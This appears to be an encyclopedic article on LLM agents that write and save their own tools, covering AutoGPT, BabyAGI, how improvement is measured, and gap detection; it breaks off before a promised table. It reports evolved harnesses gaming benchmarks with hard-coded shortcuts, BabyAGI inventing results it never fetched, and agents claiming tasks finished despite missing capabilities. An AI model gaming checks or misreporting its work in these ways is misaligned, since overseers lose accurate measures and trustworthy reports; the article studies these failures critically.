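# Self-improving LLM agents that write their own tools: how reliable they are and why they tend to stall

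## What a tool-writing agent is and what counts as improvement

A tool-writing agent is a program that uses a large language model to write code when it lacks a capability, then saves that code and reuses it on later tasks. It is one kind of self-improving, or "self-evolving", agent. The idea became widely known in 2023 through AutoGPT and BabyAGI, the first popular programs to run a language model in a loop toward a goal, and by 2026 it had its own surveys, benchmarks and disputes about method. In most of these systems the language model itself never changes, so any improvement has to come from the code and notes the agent accumulates.

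### Model, harness, tools and skills

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and it keeps no memory between requests. If an office manager asks a model without tools to total the thirty invoices in a folder, it can explain how to add them up but cannot open the folder.

In an agent, ordinary software sends the model the request and a list of available actions. The model replies with one action, and the software carries it out and sends back the result. This repeats until the model replies with a final answer. The software is called the harness (many researchers write "scaffold"), and it also controls how much of the history the model receives at each step. Each action on the list is a tool, which is a piece of executable code with a name, a description and defined inputs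 and outputs. A reply that names a tool and fills in its inputs is a tool call. For example, an agent that processes invoices might begin with one tool that lists the files in a folder and another that runs a Python program, but none that reads a PDF invoice.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent at time $t$ as a pair $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the model's weights and $\Sigma_t$ is the harness. The harness, $\Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$, consists of the standing instructions, the memory, the set of tools, and the control logic. A separate term, $X_t$, covers the working state of the current task, such as intermediate plans, which normally disappears when the task ends.

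A library is the store of tools or skills that persists from one task to the next. A skill is larger and less strictly defined than a tool. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder of instructions, scripts and other resources that an agent loads when a task needs it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later published this format as an open standard. An invoice skill might contain the script that reads the PDFs and a page of advice to count credit notes as negative, use the amount after tax, and list any file that would not open.

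The systematic review *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill more strictly, as $S = (C, \pi, T, R)$. $C$ is the condition under which the skill applies, $\pi$ the steps to follow, $T$ the condition for stopping and $R$ the interface, with a name, inputs and outputs. The review describes a tool as having a fixed interface but making no decisions of its own. Ren and colleagues instead count any saved, reusable change to the agent as a skill, even one stored in the weights.

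### From a gap to a saved tool

The full loop has six stages. In the invoice case they run like this:

1. The agent opens the first invoice as plain text, gets unreadable characters and concludes that no existing tool will do. This is gap detection.
2. It writes a Python function that extracts the text of a PDF and returns the amount next to the words "Total due".
3. The function has to pass an admission check before it enters the library. The weakest check is that the code runs without an error. A better one compares its output with a few invoices that a person has already read.
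4. The harness stores the function under a name such as `read_invoice_total`, with a description of what it does.
5. A month later another folder arrives, and the agent has to find the tool again among everything else in the library.
6. The agent calls the tool and works with the result. Because this is a different task from the one that prompted the tool, the call counts as reuse.

An error at one stage can go unnoticed in later stages. For example, a function that reads "Subtotal" instead of "Total due" runs without crashing, passes the weak check, and then returns the wrong figure for every folder the office receives.

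*Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem similar to the invoice problem, in which agents answer questions from thousands of raw data files. Such agents typically write parsers and scripts for one question and discard them before the next. One question about fraud reports depended on 52 separate state files, and opening and cleaning them one by one used up all 30 steps the agent was allowed. The paper's system, TEAL, gives the agent a library of reusable tools. One component searches records of past runs for wasted steps and errors, and another writes the tools. TEAL then reruns the original questions to decide which tools to keep. The rerun matters because a data tool can run without errors and still drop rows or read a table at the wrong level of detail, which is the subtotal error on a larger scale.

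Jiang and colleagues divide the life of a skill into seven stages: discovery, practice, distillation, storage, retrieval, execution, and evaluation. Most of these match steps in the loop above, but the loop doesn't include evaluation, in which a person or program monitors the skill after deployment and revises or retires it. Monitoring is useful because suppliers redesign their invoices, so a tool that passed its check in March may fail in June.

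### Three levels of change

If the invoice agent stopped after stage two, it would write twenty lines of Python, run them and report the total, and the harness would discard the script. The agent would then have to write a new script next month. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, only $X_t$ has changed, so they would not count this as self-improvement. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* describes a real example of this repeated work, in which staff kept seeing Claude write the same script to apply the company's styling.

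A library that persists across tasks changes $\mathcal{T}_t$, or the instructions and memory if it holds skills. Each tool or skill mostly affects the tasks that use it. An invoice reader, for example, has little effect on a task without invoices, except that its description adds to the text the model has to process. According to Anthropic, a skill's summary takes up about 50 tokens (word fragments) and its full instructions about 500. The agent reads the full instructions only when it needs them.

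An agent that edits its own harness can change everything in $\Sigma_t$, including the control logic. The invoice agent might rewrite the loop that runs it to require a second, matching calculation before it gives any numerical answer. That could help with invoices but would slow down every other task with a numerical answer. The permitted scope of such edits depends on the system. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, compared agents in two harnesses: MiniSWE, whose inner source code the agent could rewrite, and OpenAI's Codex, where it could change only the outer layer of prompts, skills, configuration and external orchestration. People begin to use the term recursive self-improvement when the editable part includes the procedure that proposes the edits. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, cautions that repeated optimisation alone does not qualify, since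 the gains must also make the system better at producing further gains.

A tool-writing agent improves by changing its library, without retraining the model. The library is a set of files, so a person can read it, delete a bad tool or copy the whole thing elsewhere. Yang and colleagues moved one of their libraries unchanged into three other harnesses and saw accuracy rise by up to 16.3 points. Retraining changes the model's weights, $\theta_t$, which requires training data, access to those weights and a good deal of computation, and nobody can read the result line by line.

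The price is a limit on what a fixed model can gain. Its library can hold only programs that the model was able to write at least once. What the library can do is spare the agent the cost of writing them again, and turn a success that came one time in five into one that comes nearly every time. (The limit loosens if a stronger model writes the tools. In the TEAL experiments Claude Opus 4.8 did all the tool-building, including for weaker models.)

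### What counts as improvement

An agent has improved if it solves a larger share of held-out tasks at equal cost, or the same share at lower cost. Held-out tasks are tasks that play no part in the improvement process and serve only to measure its result. Ren and colleagues write the success rate after round $t$ as

$$m_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}},\; \tau \sim A_t(x)}\left[\Phi(x, \tau)\right], \qquad b_t \le B_{\max}.$$

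For each task $x$ drawn from the held-out set, the agent produces a run $\tau$, which $\Phi$ scores 1 for a correct total and 0 otherwise. The result is the average of these scores, with cumulative spending $b_t$ kept under a cap.

Suppose the office sets aside 200 invoice folders that the agent never sees while it builds its library. The plain agent gets 120 right at 40 cents a folder. The agent with the library has improved if it gets 152 right at the same cost, or 120 right at 15 cents a folder. If it gets 152 right at 80 cents, the office can't tell whether it has improved until the plain agent has also had 80 cents a folder to spend. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of equal-budget comparison on command-line tasks in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* and found no advantage from automatic harness editing.

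"The agent wrote 40 tools" does not meet this standard because it measures only how much the agent writes. Ten of the 40 may be near-copies of the invoice reader, the agent may never call another ten, and one may be the function that returns subtotals. The score on the 200 folders could still be 120 or less.

Solving a task after more attempts also doesn't count as improvement, because extra attempts raise the chance of success even if the agent learns nothing between them. If a plain agent has a 30% chance of getting a folder right on each independent try, its chance of getting it right at least once in five tries is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues ran an unchanged agent eight times on each of 97 tasks from a banking benchmark, with nothing written or saved between runs. It solved 27.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 54.6% at least once in eight.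 The office manager also has no answer key, so could not tell which of the eight totals was right.

Held-out tasks also guard against mistaking benchmark shortcuts for improvement. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, examined 21 cases in which an evolved harness scored significantly higher than the original on the tasks used to develop it. They gave the original harness the same computing budget as the evolved one, and separately disabled any shortcuts they could find in the evolved one. On average, shortcuts that exploited quirks of the benchmark explained 54% of the gain, and extra computation explained another 14%. The 54% is a minimum, since they surely missed some shortcuts. In one run on a simulator of household chores, the agent's new harness used hard-coded rules to get a perfect score on the development tasks and never called the language model. Similarly,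 an invoice tool that looked up last month's totals in a built-in table would get last month's folders right but couldn't handle new ones.

Improvement should be measured by cost as well as success. *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two can change independently. One method cut the number of turns in four of six settings, while another lengthened even the successful runs by 39.4% in one setting. In *Beneath the Surface*, eight of the eleven agents that became more reliable also cost more per attempt. Such agents can still be good value. One of them solved 56.7% of the banking tasks at least once in four attempts, more than the original agent managed in eight, and for less money. But the search that produced it cost about as much as 1,600 further attempts by the original agent, so whether the search is worth the expense depends on how many tasks the new agent is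 then used for.

The TEAL results come close to the standard. Yang and colleagues froze each library and tested it on separate questions from the same collection of files, giving the agent the same step limit with and without the library. At 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 9.3 points on one benchmark and 21.7 on another. The smaller gain is about five questions out of 53, and the step limit does not include the work of building the library. *Predict Before You Modify* (Zhao, 2026) applies a stricter test and reports gains that persist when the token budget includes the evolution itself. However, it compares its system with HyperAgents, another self-modifying system, so the result does not show an advantage over a plain model.

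### Stall and degradation

An agent has stalled when further rounds of the loop bring no measurable gain on held-out tasks. The invoice agent, for example, can add a tool a day while its score stays at 152 out of 200. An agent also stalls if it reaches 200, because the score can't go any higher.

The word "measurable" matters in that definition because small changes in a score can be due to chance. With 200 folders and a success rate of 60%, the score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 5. A rise from 120 successful folders to 126 is only 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) tested seven methods on six models and found that the typical margin between methods was smaller than the gap between two runs of the same method. Some reported gains will therefore be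 luck, and some agents reported as stalled will have made small gains that the test was too coarse to detect.

Degradation means that further rounds make the agent worse than it was, or worse than the plain model. If the invoice agent falls from 152 to 135, it has degraded but is still worth having because it beats the plain model. If it falls to 110, it is worse than the plain model, and the office should delete the library. Both kinds of loss occur in practice. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Chen (2026) had models rewrite expert-written skills for thirty rounds without any feedback, and success on one benchmark dropped by 15 points on average. In five of the 21 cases that Ding and colleagues examined, the evolved harness did worse on held-out tasks than the one it replaced, despite scoring higher in development.

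A rising average success rate can also hide losses. All sixteen evolved agents in *Beneath the Surface* solved some tasks that the original agent had failed in all eight attempts, but all sixteen also failed some that it had solved. One agent gained thirteen tasks and lost ten while its average success rate rose by 5.2 points. An office would want to know if its agent had learned to read scanned invoices but could no longer read invoices in euros. Ren and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how often an agent fails on tasks it used to solve, alongside its success rate.

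## AutoGPT and BabyAGI

AutoGPT and BabyAGI appeared within days of each other in spring 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Their users ran into problems that later agents also had. Neither original program kept a library of tools, and BabyAGI gained one only in 2024, when its author rewrote it.

### One cycle of AutoGPT

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. AutoGPT's documentation gives the idea as "let an LLM decide what to do over and over", with the result of each action going back into the prompt. If an office manager had asked it to total thirty invoices, one cycle would have run like this:

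1. **Goal.** The manager types a name for the agent, a role and up to five goals. The program puts them into a standing prompt, together with a fixed list of commands.
2. **Sub-tasks.** GPT-4 replies with its reasoning, a short plan and a criticism of that plan. The sub-tasks are lines in the plan, such as "list the files" and "read each invoice".
3. **Command.** The same reply names one command and its inputs, for example `search_files` and the name of the folder.
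4. **Result.** The manager approves the command, and the program runs it and records the output.
5. **Next prompt.** The program sends GPT-4 the goals, the commands and as much of the recent history as will fit, and the cycle starts again.

The run ended when the model issued the command `task_complete`, so the model decided for itself whether it had finished.

Weng (2023), in an overview of language-model agents, printed AutoGPT's full prompt as it stood that June. It listed 20 commands, including several for working with code. The model could save code with `write_to_file`, run it with `execute_python_file`, and create tests with `write_tests`. It could also submit code and suggestions to `improve_code` and get back a revised version. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), a copy from 19 April, also includes `execute_shell`, which ran commands on the operating system.

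AutoGPT could therefore write, run and fix a script to read PDF invoices, but it had no command for adding the script to the list of commands its prompt allowed. `execute_python_file` took only a file name, so the model would have had to edit the script to use it on another folder. A month later, the prompt would contain no description of the script, and the model would have had to find the file by searching.

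Richards nevertheless announced that code execution let AutoGPT "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". In the demonstration, as Digital Trends described it, AutoGPT read a small maths library, revised it and added tests. The tests exposed a misspelling of "radius", which AutoGPT corrected before running them again. This was useful debugging, but it improved the maths library, not AutoGPT itself.

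Some observers speculated that AutoGPT could edit its own source code. Its commands may well have permitted this, since the source was stored in ordinary text files. But changes to a running Python program's files generally have no effect until someone restarts the program.

### The original BabyAGI

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capital investor, wrote BabyAGI after noticing people who used ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder". According to Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023), Nakajima first wanted to automate a whole company, and a friend came up with the name. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, though the program was not an AGI. The script was only about 140 lines long, according to VIPS's teaching page *BabyAGI (Original 2023)*.

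AutoGPT's plan was part of each reply, whereas BabyAGI kept a separate task list and worked through it with three prompts. LangChain, an open-source library for linking prompts together, published its own version of the code in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*:

- **Execute.** The program takes the first task off the list and asks the model to perform it. It saves the answer in a database that finds text by similarity of meaning.
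- **Create tasks.** A second prompt shows the model that answer and the unfinished tasks, and asks for new tasks that don't overlap with them.
- **Reprioritise.** A third prompt asks the model to reorder the list, with an instruction not to remove anything.

In the first step, "execute", the model could only write text about the task because it had no tools. Kahn reported that Nakajima's original "didn't actually execute its responses", and the guide itself describes BabyAGI as able to "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

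In the guide's sample run, the objective is a weather report for San Francisco. The model writes that it has gathered the data and gives a range of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, then gives 60 to 70 one task later. It had no access to weather data, so it invented both ranges. The code helps explain the contradiction, because it passed the model the names of earlier tasks but not their results, so the model could not see its first forecast. A second guide, LangChain's *BabyAGI with Tools*, describes the plain execution step as "just an LLM which made stuff up".

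That second guide gives the model a web search tool, which it uses to find a real reading of 46 degrees and partly cloudy. The task list is still a problem. It grows from one task to eight after the first step and to nineteen after the second, even though the model has by then written a usable two-sentence report. The next task is to format the report for readability, but the model gives general advice about headings and bullet points instead of formatting it.

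Nothing in the loop checked whether the objective had been met. Each cycle could add tasks, the third prompt forbade removing them, and the sample run stopped only because LangChain had capped it at three cycles. The original BabyAGI wrote no tools, and a run accumulated only a list of tasks and a store of text.

### The 2024 versions, which do write tools

Every's *Building AI That Builds Itself* reports that Nakajima made seven more versions of BabyAGI, each named after an animal. In September 2024 he archived the original and replaced it with a different program under the same name. According to the new BabyAGI's documentation, the best route to a general agent is "to build the simplest thing that can build itself".

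BabyAGI's core is functionz, a framework that stores Python functions in a database. Each entry can record a description, the outside libraries the function needs, any secret keys it uses and the other functions it calls. These dependencies form a graph. In the documentation's example, `cylinder_volume` calls `circle_area`, so the framework loads both when an agent requests `cylinder_volume`. Any change to `circle_area`, whether a correction or a mistake, therefore affects every function that depends on it. The framework also logs the inputs, outputs and errors of every call, which would let someone count how often each function is reused.

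The function `process_user_input` writes new tools. Given the request "Grab today's score from ESPN and email it", it first checks whether an existing function can do the job. If not, it breaks the job into smaller reusable functions, writes them and combines them into a final one. A later request could then reuse the email function. This process includes gap detection, writing and storage, but the documentation describes no check that a new function must pass before it is saved.

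With `self_build`, a user supplies a description, such as "A sales person at an enterprise SaaS company", and a number of tasks. The model makes up that many tasks such a person might request and passes each one to `process_user_input`, so the library can grow before anyone has asked for anything. The weakness is that the same model makes up the tasks and writes the functions to handle them.

Nakajima acknowledges on the project's front page, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, that he "has never held a job as a developer" and that the framework is "Not meant for production use". The documentation adds that the self-building features may not work as intended and that the code they generate is minimal.

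*BabyAGI 2o* (Nakajima, 2024), a smaller related project released by October 2024, is a complete tool-writing agent in one 174-line file. It starts with tools for creating or updating a tool, installing a Python package and marking the task as complete. To make a new tool, the model supplies a name, code, a description and the inputs. The program runs the code and, if Python raises no error, adds the function to the list of tools that the model receives on its next turn.

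This check is weak because Python does not run the body of a function when it runs the definition. An invoice reader with the subtotal error would pass, and so would a tool that crashes the first time the agent calls it. After a crash, the program returns the error message to the model, which can then rewrite the tool, but a wrong figure produces no error message. The loop stops after 50 turns or when the model calls `task_completed`, a function that only returns a sentence confirming that the task is complete.

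The program keeps its tools in memory and exits after one task, so the tools are lost at the end of each run. This matches the project's introduction, which says the functions are "not stored", but not its feature list, which mentions reuse "in future tasks". Nakajima's stated aim was to connect the program to the functionz database later.

### Loops, lost context and the bill

Users of AutoGPT soon complained that it repeated the same sub-task endlessly. Developers said this happened because it could not remember what it had already done. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the finite context window, which limits how much text a model can process at once, could make the agent "go off the rails". AutoGPT's prompt stated a limit of about 4,000 words and instructed the model to save important information to files immediately. That helped only if the model later opened the right file.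 An agent totalling thirty invoices could lose the first few totals from its prompt before it reached the last invoice, and it might then start again from the top.

Errors also built on each other, because the model's main source of feedback was its own output. In an ordinary chat the user can correct each answer, but in AutoGPT the model wrote the plan, criticised it and decided when the job was complete. An early mistake became part of the next prompt. For example, if each step has a 95% chance of being right and nothing ever corrects a wrong one, a run of 50 steps has a $0.95^{50}$, or roughly 8%, chance of containing no error.

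Journalists had similar experiences. Will Knight of *Wired* asked AutoGPT to find a public figure's email address, and it failed to find the right one. Avram Piltch of *Tom's Hardware* thought it "might be too autonomous to be useful" because it asked no questions when a request was unclear. Its prompt instructed it to work with "No user assistance". The user could approve or refuse a command, but approving a sensible-looking command does little to correct a bad plan.

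According to Weng, models made formatting errors and sometimes refused to follow an instruction, so a lot of AutoGPT's code was for parsing their replies.

All of this cost money, because the program paid for every turn of the loop. In 2023 OpenAI charged at least $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input to GPT-4 and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. Suppose a run made 50 calls, each with 6,000 tokens in and 500 out:

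$$50 \times \left(6 \times \$0.03 + 0.5 \times \$0.06\right) = 50 \times \$0.21 = \$10.50$$

Input accounts for $9.00 of that, because the program had to resend the goals, the command list and the history with every call. A repeated step therefore cost about as much as a useful one, and a loop that ran overnight could make thousands of calls. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental large charges were the most immediate risk of these programs.

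### Controlled tests

User complaints show what can go wrong with AutoGPT, but not whether it did better or worse than GPT-4 alone. *GAIA* (2023) compared them on a benchmark of questions for general assistants, which have short, unambiguous answers but often require web browsing or other tools. It tested GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools) that a person had picked for each question, and AutoGPT running on GPT-4. *GAIA* describes AutoGPT's results as disappointing.

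*MMAC-Copilot* (2024), a paper on a later agent, lists the scores on GAIA's private test questions. The last two columns of the table show the score on the hardest questions and the overall average.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.68% | 1.89% | 0% | 4.00% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 15.05% | 0.63% | 0% | 5.00% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.30% | 9.70% | 0% | 14.60% |

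The test has 300 questions, so AutoGPT answered 15 correctly and GPT-4 alone answered 12. A gap of three questions could easily be luck, and AutoGPT's loop also gave it extra calls to the model. At $10.50 an attempt, a 5% success rate would mean spending $210 per correct answer.

GPT-4 did about three times as well when a person chose its plugins, which suggests that choosing the right tool was a large part of AutoGPT's problem, though the plugins may also have been better than AutoGPT's commands. None of the three systems had a library of tools it had made itself, so the test doesn't show whether saved tools help.

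*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) varied the model instead. It tested AutoGPT-style agents in two simulated environments: WebShop, an online store, and ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. On 134 ALFWorld games, the agent succeeded 48.5% of the time with GPT-4, 8.2% with Claude and 7.5% with GPT-3.5. On 50 shopping tasks, the figures were 24%, 14% and 12%. A small model trained on human examples scored 22.7% on the shopping tasks, so GPT-4's lead over it was equivalent to less than one purchase in 50. The experiment shows how much the loop depended on the model, but not whether the loop improved results, because GPT-4 wasn't tested without it.

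The same researchers also gave each agent suggestions from a second, much simpler program, which tended to repeat itself on ALFWorld. In one log, it tried to go to the same cabinet more than a dozen times in a row. GPT-3.5 often followed the repetitive advice, and its successes fell from ten games to four. GPT-4 rejected most of it, and its successes rose from 65 to 69. The stronger model was evidently better at ignoring bad text in its own prompt, which an agent must do to escape a loop.

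A third group tried AutoGPT on MiniWoB++, a set of small browser tasks, and reported in *AutoGen* (2023) that they struggled to make it follow the benchmark's instructions. AutoGen is a rival framework, so its developers were not neutral, but their difficulty matches what Weng wrote about unreliable replies.

### Both projects by 2026

The company behind AutoGPT raised $12 million in October 2023 and eventually built a different product. ToolBrain's *AutoGPT Review 2026* (2026) distinguishes the original codebase, which is now unsupported and has known security holes, from a platform that the company wrote from scratch. The platform is under active development, and release notes from AutoGPT (2026) for April list subscription billing, scheduled agents and limits based on what each user's model calls cost.

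BabyAGI remained a personal experiment. What's Trending in AI's *BabyAGI* dates the last code change to 31 January 2026. AgentWiki lists a BabyAGI 3, a small assistant for research, email and scheduling.

Better models have since reduced several of the 2023 failures, most clearly those caused by formatting. AutoGPT could only ask the model, in its prompt, for a reply that Python could parse. BabyAGI 2o requires a model with built-in support for tool calls, which is one reason it fits in 174 lines. Context windows have also grown from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands, so thirty invoices can now fit in context together.

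Scores on GAIA rose too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 64.8% for an agent with Claude Opus 4, though on 165 public questions rather than the private ones used to test AutoGPT. Better models don't explain the whole rise, because FRIDAY, a 2024 agent that also ran on GPT-4, had already reached 24.25% on the private questions, nearly five times AutoGPT's score.

The cost now depends heavily on the model and harness. On the same leaderboard, o4-mini scored 58.2% at about $0.44 a question. Claude Opus 4, in a different harness, scored 57.6% at about $10.20 a question, close to the $10.50 of the 2023 example.

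Looping has been harder to fix. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) found that about a fifth of the actions of two web agents were repeats, and both harnesses needed a rule that halts the run when the agent keeps repeating actions. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) examined 3,718 runs by eleven models that operate software through its screen interface, and found that failure was still closely associated with repeated actions that made no progress. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks, about 64%, but had the lowest reported score for recovering from its own mistakes. That score doesn't necessarily mean it is worse at recovering than the others, because it may have made fewer mistakes that were easy to recover from.

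In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) takes a different approach to self-improvement with ActiveGraph, a successor to BabyAGI that records every model call, tool call and rule change in a permanent log. A developer can copy a run up to any point, change one thing and let the copy continue. If the change comes at step 150 of a 200-step run, the program reuses the saved replies for the earlier steps and runs only the steps from 150 onward. This could let a developer see what a new tool changes without paying to rerun the whole task, though ruling out chance would take many such comparisons. Nakajima leaves the self-improving agent to future work and reports no gain in task accuracy.

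## Noticing a missing capability and writing the tool

Systems use different triggers to decide when an agent should write a new tool. The 2024 version of BabyAGI asks the model whether an existing function can do the job. Other systems wait for an error, search the tool library, or review old runs. Each trigger leads the agent to build some unnecessary tools and overlook some it needs.

After deciding to build a tool, the agent has to choose its inputs and outputs and then write code that correctly implements them. Many experiments give the agent part of the answer, such as which capability is missing or what the inputs should be. Their success rates are therefore hard to compare with those of an agent given only a request.

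### What prompts an agent to build

The simplest trigger for writing a new tool is failure at a task. *Towards AGI* (Kar, Zonunpuia and Ralte, 2026) describes an agent that first tries each task with its existing tools. If that fails, a separate code-writing model makes a new tool. If the failures continue, the system trains a copy of the agent, which replaces the original once it performs better. This process depends on recognising failure, which is easy when a program crashes but hard when the output is wrong but plausible, such as when an invoice reader returns the subtotal instead of the total.

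*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called UCT. When UCT needs a tool, its harness searches a library of built-in tools and tools the agent has made. If the harness finds nothing suitable, it issues a "build ticket" that describes the missing tool and the relevant context. A separate process then writes and tests the tool, so the debugging record doesn't fill up the model's context for the original task.

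Some agents look for missing capabilities outside the current task. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, sets itself tasks and learns the skills they require. *ToolSmith* (2026) works from records of past runs, as TEAL does, and has GPT-5 write tools for agents that search through text and images. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), describes MetaAgent, which also builds from accumulated experience, and Test-Time Tool Evolution, which writes tools in the middle of a task. A tool written mid-task can still help the agent finish that task, whereas a later review comes too late for that but can show how often the same need arose.

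With any of these triggers, an agent can build a tool that it doesn't need or fail to build one that it does. For the invoice agent, the mistakes might look like this:

| Trigger | Builds a tool it doesn't need | Misses a tool it does need |
|---|---|---|
| Error or failed task | One corrupt file causes a crash, and the agent writes a new PDF reader | The subtotal reader returns wrong figures without an error |
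| Failed library search | A suitable tool exists, but its description uses the word "bill" | The search returns a receipt reader that is close but wrong |
| The model's own judgement | The model writes a tool to add two numbers | The model guesses a total instead of reading the file |
| Self-set curriculum | The agent practises on tax forms that nobody will send | The office uses a file format that the agent never thought to practise on |
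| Review of past runs | A step that recurred in one unusual month never recurs again | The first folder in a new format arrives before any run involving it |

Failing to notice a missing capability does the most damage when nobody finds out. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark on whether agents know when not to act, includes tasks that the available tools cannot complete. The agent passes if it says so. It fails if it claims to have finished without mentioning the missing capability, or if it finds a workaround, even though a tool-writing agent should look for one. But an agent has to notice the missing capability before it can either abstain or write a tool.

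Benchmarks for tool-writing agents often don't test whether an agent builds tools it doesn't need. Shen and colleagues assembled 959 questions for UCT and first removed those that a model could answer from its own knowledge. This makes sense for measuring whether tools help, but the test would barely penalize an agent that built a tool for every question.

### Whether agents can judge their own abilities

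In most of these systems a developer chose the trigger, and it stays the same however much the agent changes. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that this will limit self-improvement. They borrow the idea of metacognition from psychology, where it means a person's ability to monitor and control their own learning. It has three components in their account:

- **Knowledge** of one's own abilities, of what a task demands and of the available ways to learn.
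- **Planning** what to learn next and how.
- **Evaluation** of whether the learning worked, so that the next plan is better.

Liu and van der Schaar give the example of an athlete with good endurance and poor agility who takes up a new sport. The athlete chooses suitable drills, keeps track of passing accuracy and looks for a coach when practice alone stops helping. They call metacognition intrinsic when the agent manages its own learning in this way, and extrinsic when a fixed procedure designed by people does it.

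They expect fixed procedures to fail in two situations. The first is a change of domain, since a loop that learns from answer keys is useless in a domain without them. The second is when the agent improves and the procedure no longer fits the mistakes it still makes. Suppose the invoice agent builds a tool whenever its code crashes. This works well while most of its mistakes are crashes, but once its code always runs, the remaining mistakes are wrong figures, which don't trigger tool-building.

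Liu and van der Schaar argue that even if a person programmed an agent to reflect on its learning, whether the reflection is the agent's own depends on who makes the decisions during learning. They also claim that current models already have many of the necessary ingredients.

Whether a model knows when it needs help can be measured. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 4,000 arithmetic problems. Each model first attempted every problem ten times without tools. The researchers counted a tool as necessary for that model on a problem unless it was right all ten times. They then offered the model a calculator and recorded whether it used it.

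| Model | Problems that needed the calculator | Needed but not used | Used but not needed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.9% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6% | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.1% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% |

A model that never used the calculator would have been wrong only on the problems in the first column of figures. By this count, three of the four models would have done better by never using it than by deciding for themselves. On a second set of 817 factual questions, where the tool was a search engine, all four would have done better by never using the tool. However, the count treats both kinds of mistake as equal, even though a needless calculation does very little harm and a missed one can lead to a wrong answer. Llama-3.2-3B skipped the calculator on three-quarters of the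 problems that needed it.

Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. These could often predict whether the model needed the tool for arithmetic, but were less successful on the factual questions. Most of the mistakes arose between this internal signal and the decision to call the tool, so the information was often present in the model but did not affect the decision.

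Asking a model to reason about whether it needs a tool doesn't reliably lead it to the right decision. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in 18 simulated environments in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, and the reasoning still lowered accuracy on hard tasks. Prompts that discouraged unnecessary calls also suppressed necessary ones. Their method, Probe&Prefill, did better, reducing calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy.

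These experiments concern the use of existing tools. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested the decision to write a new one. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 sessions of 11 tasks, two of which needed a capability that the starting tools lacked. In one version, the model had to decide explicitly whether to create a tool before each task. It made 111 tools across 24 sessions, compared with 114 without the decision step. The sessions had only 48 capability gaps, so both versions wrote more than two tools per gap. The model completed 28.7% of the graded tasks with the decision step and 35.8% without it, while an agent that made no tools completed 33.7%. These differences could be due to chance, but they give no sign that the decision step helped.

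The best published figures for gap detection come from a much easier test. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a cheap model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as a "dispatcher" for incoming questions. The dispatcher chose the right existing tool 95% of the time and was 96% accurate at deciding whether a question needed a new one. But the questions came from only six very different types, such as sorting words and scheduling meetings.

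Even a dispatcher that is 96% accurate can raise more false alarms than correct ones when real gaps are rare. If 10 requests in 1,000 need a new tool and the dispatcher is wrong 4% of the time in either direction, it will catch nearly all 10 but also raise about 40 false alarms. Cai and colleagues' system partly guards against this by sending unfamiliar questions to a strong model or a person and making a tool only after enough similar questions have built up.

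On this evidence, Liu and van der Schaar are right that models already have some of the self-knowledge an agent needs, but a model left to make the decision may not use it. None of these experiments ran long enough to test their larger claim that agents with fixed procedures will stop improving sooner than agents that revise their own.

### LATM and CREATOR

The dispatcher is one part of LATM ("LLMs As Tool Makers"), in which a strong, expensive model writes a tool and a cheap one uses it. GPT-4, the maker, receives three solved examples of a task and writes a Python function that solves them. It then turns three more examples into test calls. If both steps succeed, LATM packages the function with those calls, which serve as examples of how to turn a question into a function call. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the user, receives this package with each new question.

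For instance, one task gives clues about the order of five objects. GPT-4 wrote a function that tries every possible order and keeps the one that fits the clues, so GPT-3.5 only has to translate the clues into conditions.

The table compares the models with and without tools written by GPT-4. The last two columns show how often each model wrote a tool that passed LATM's own tests.

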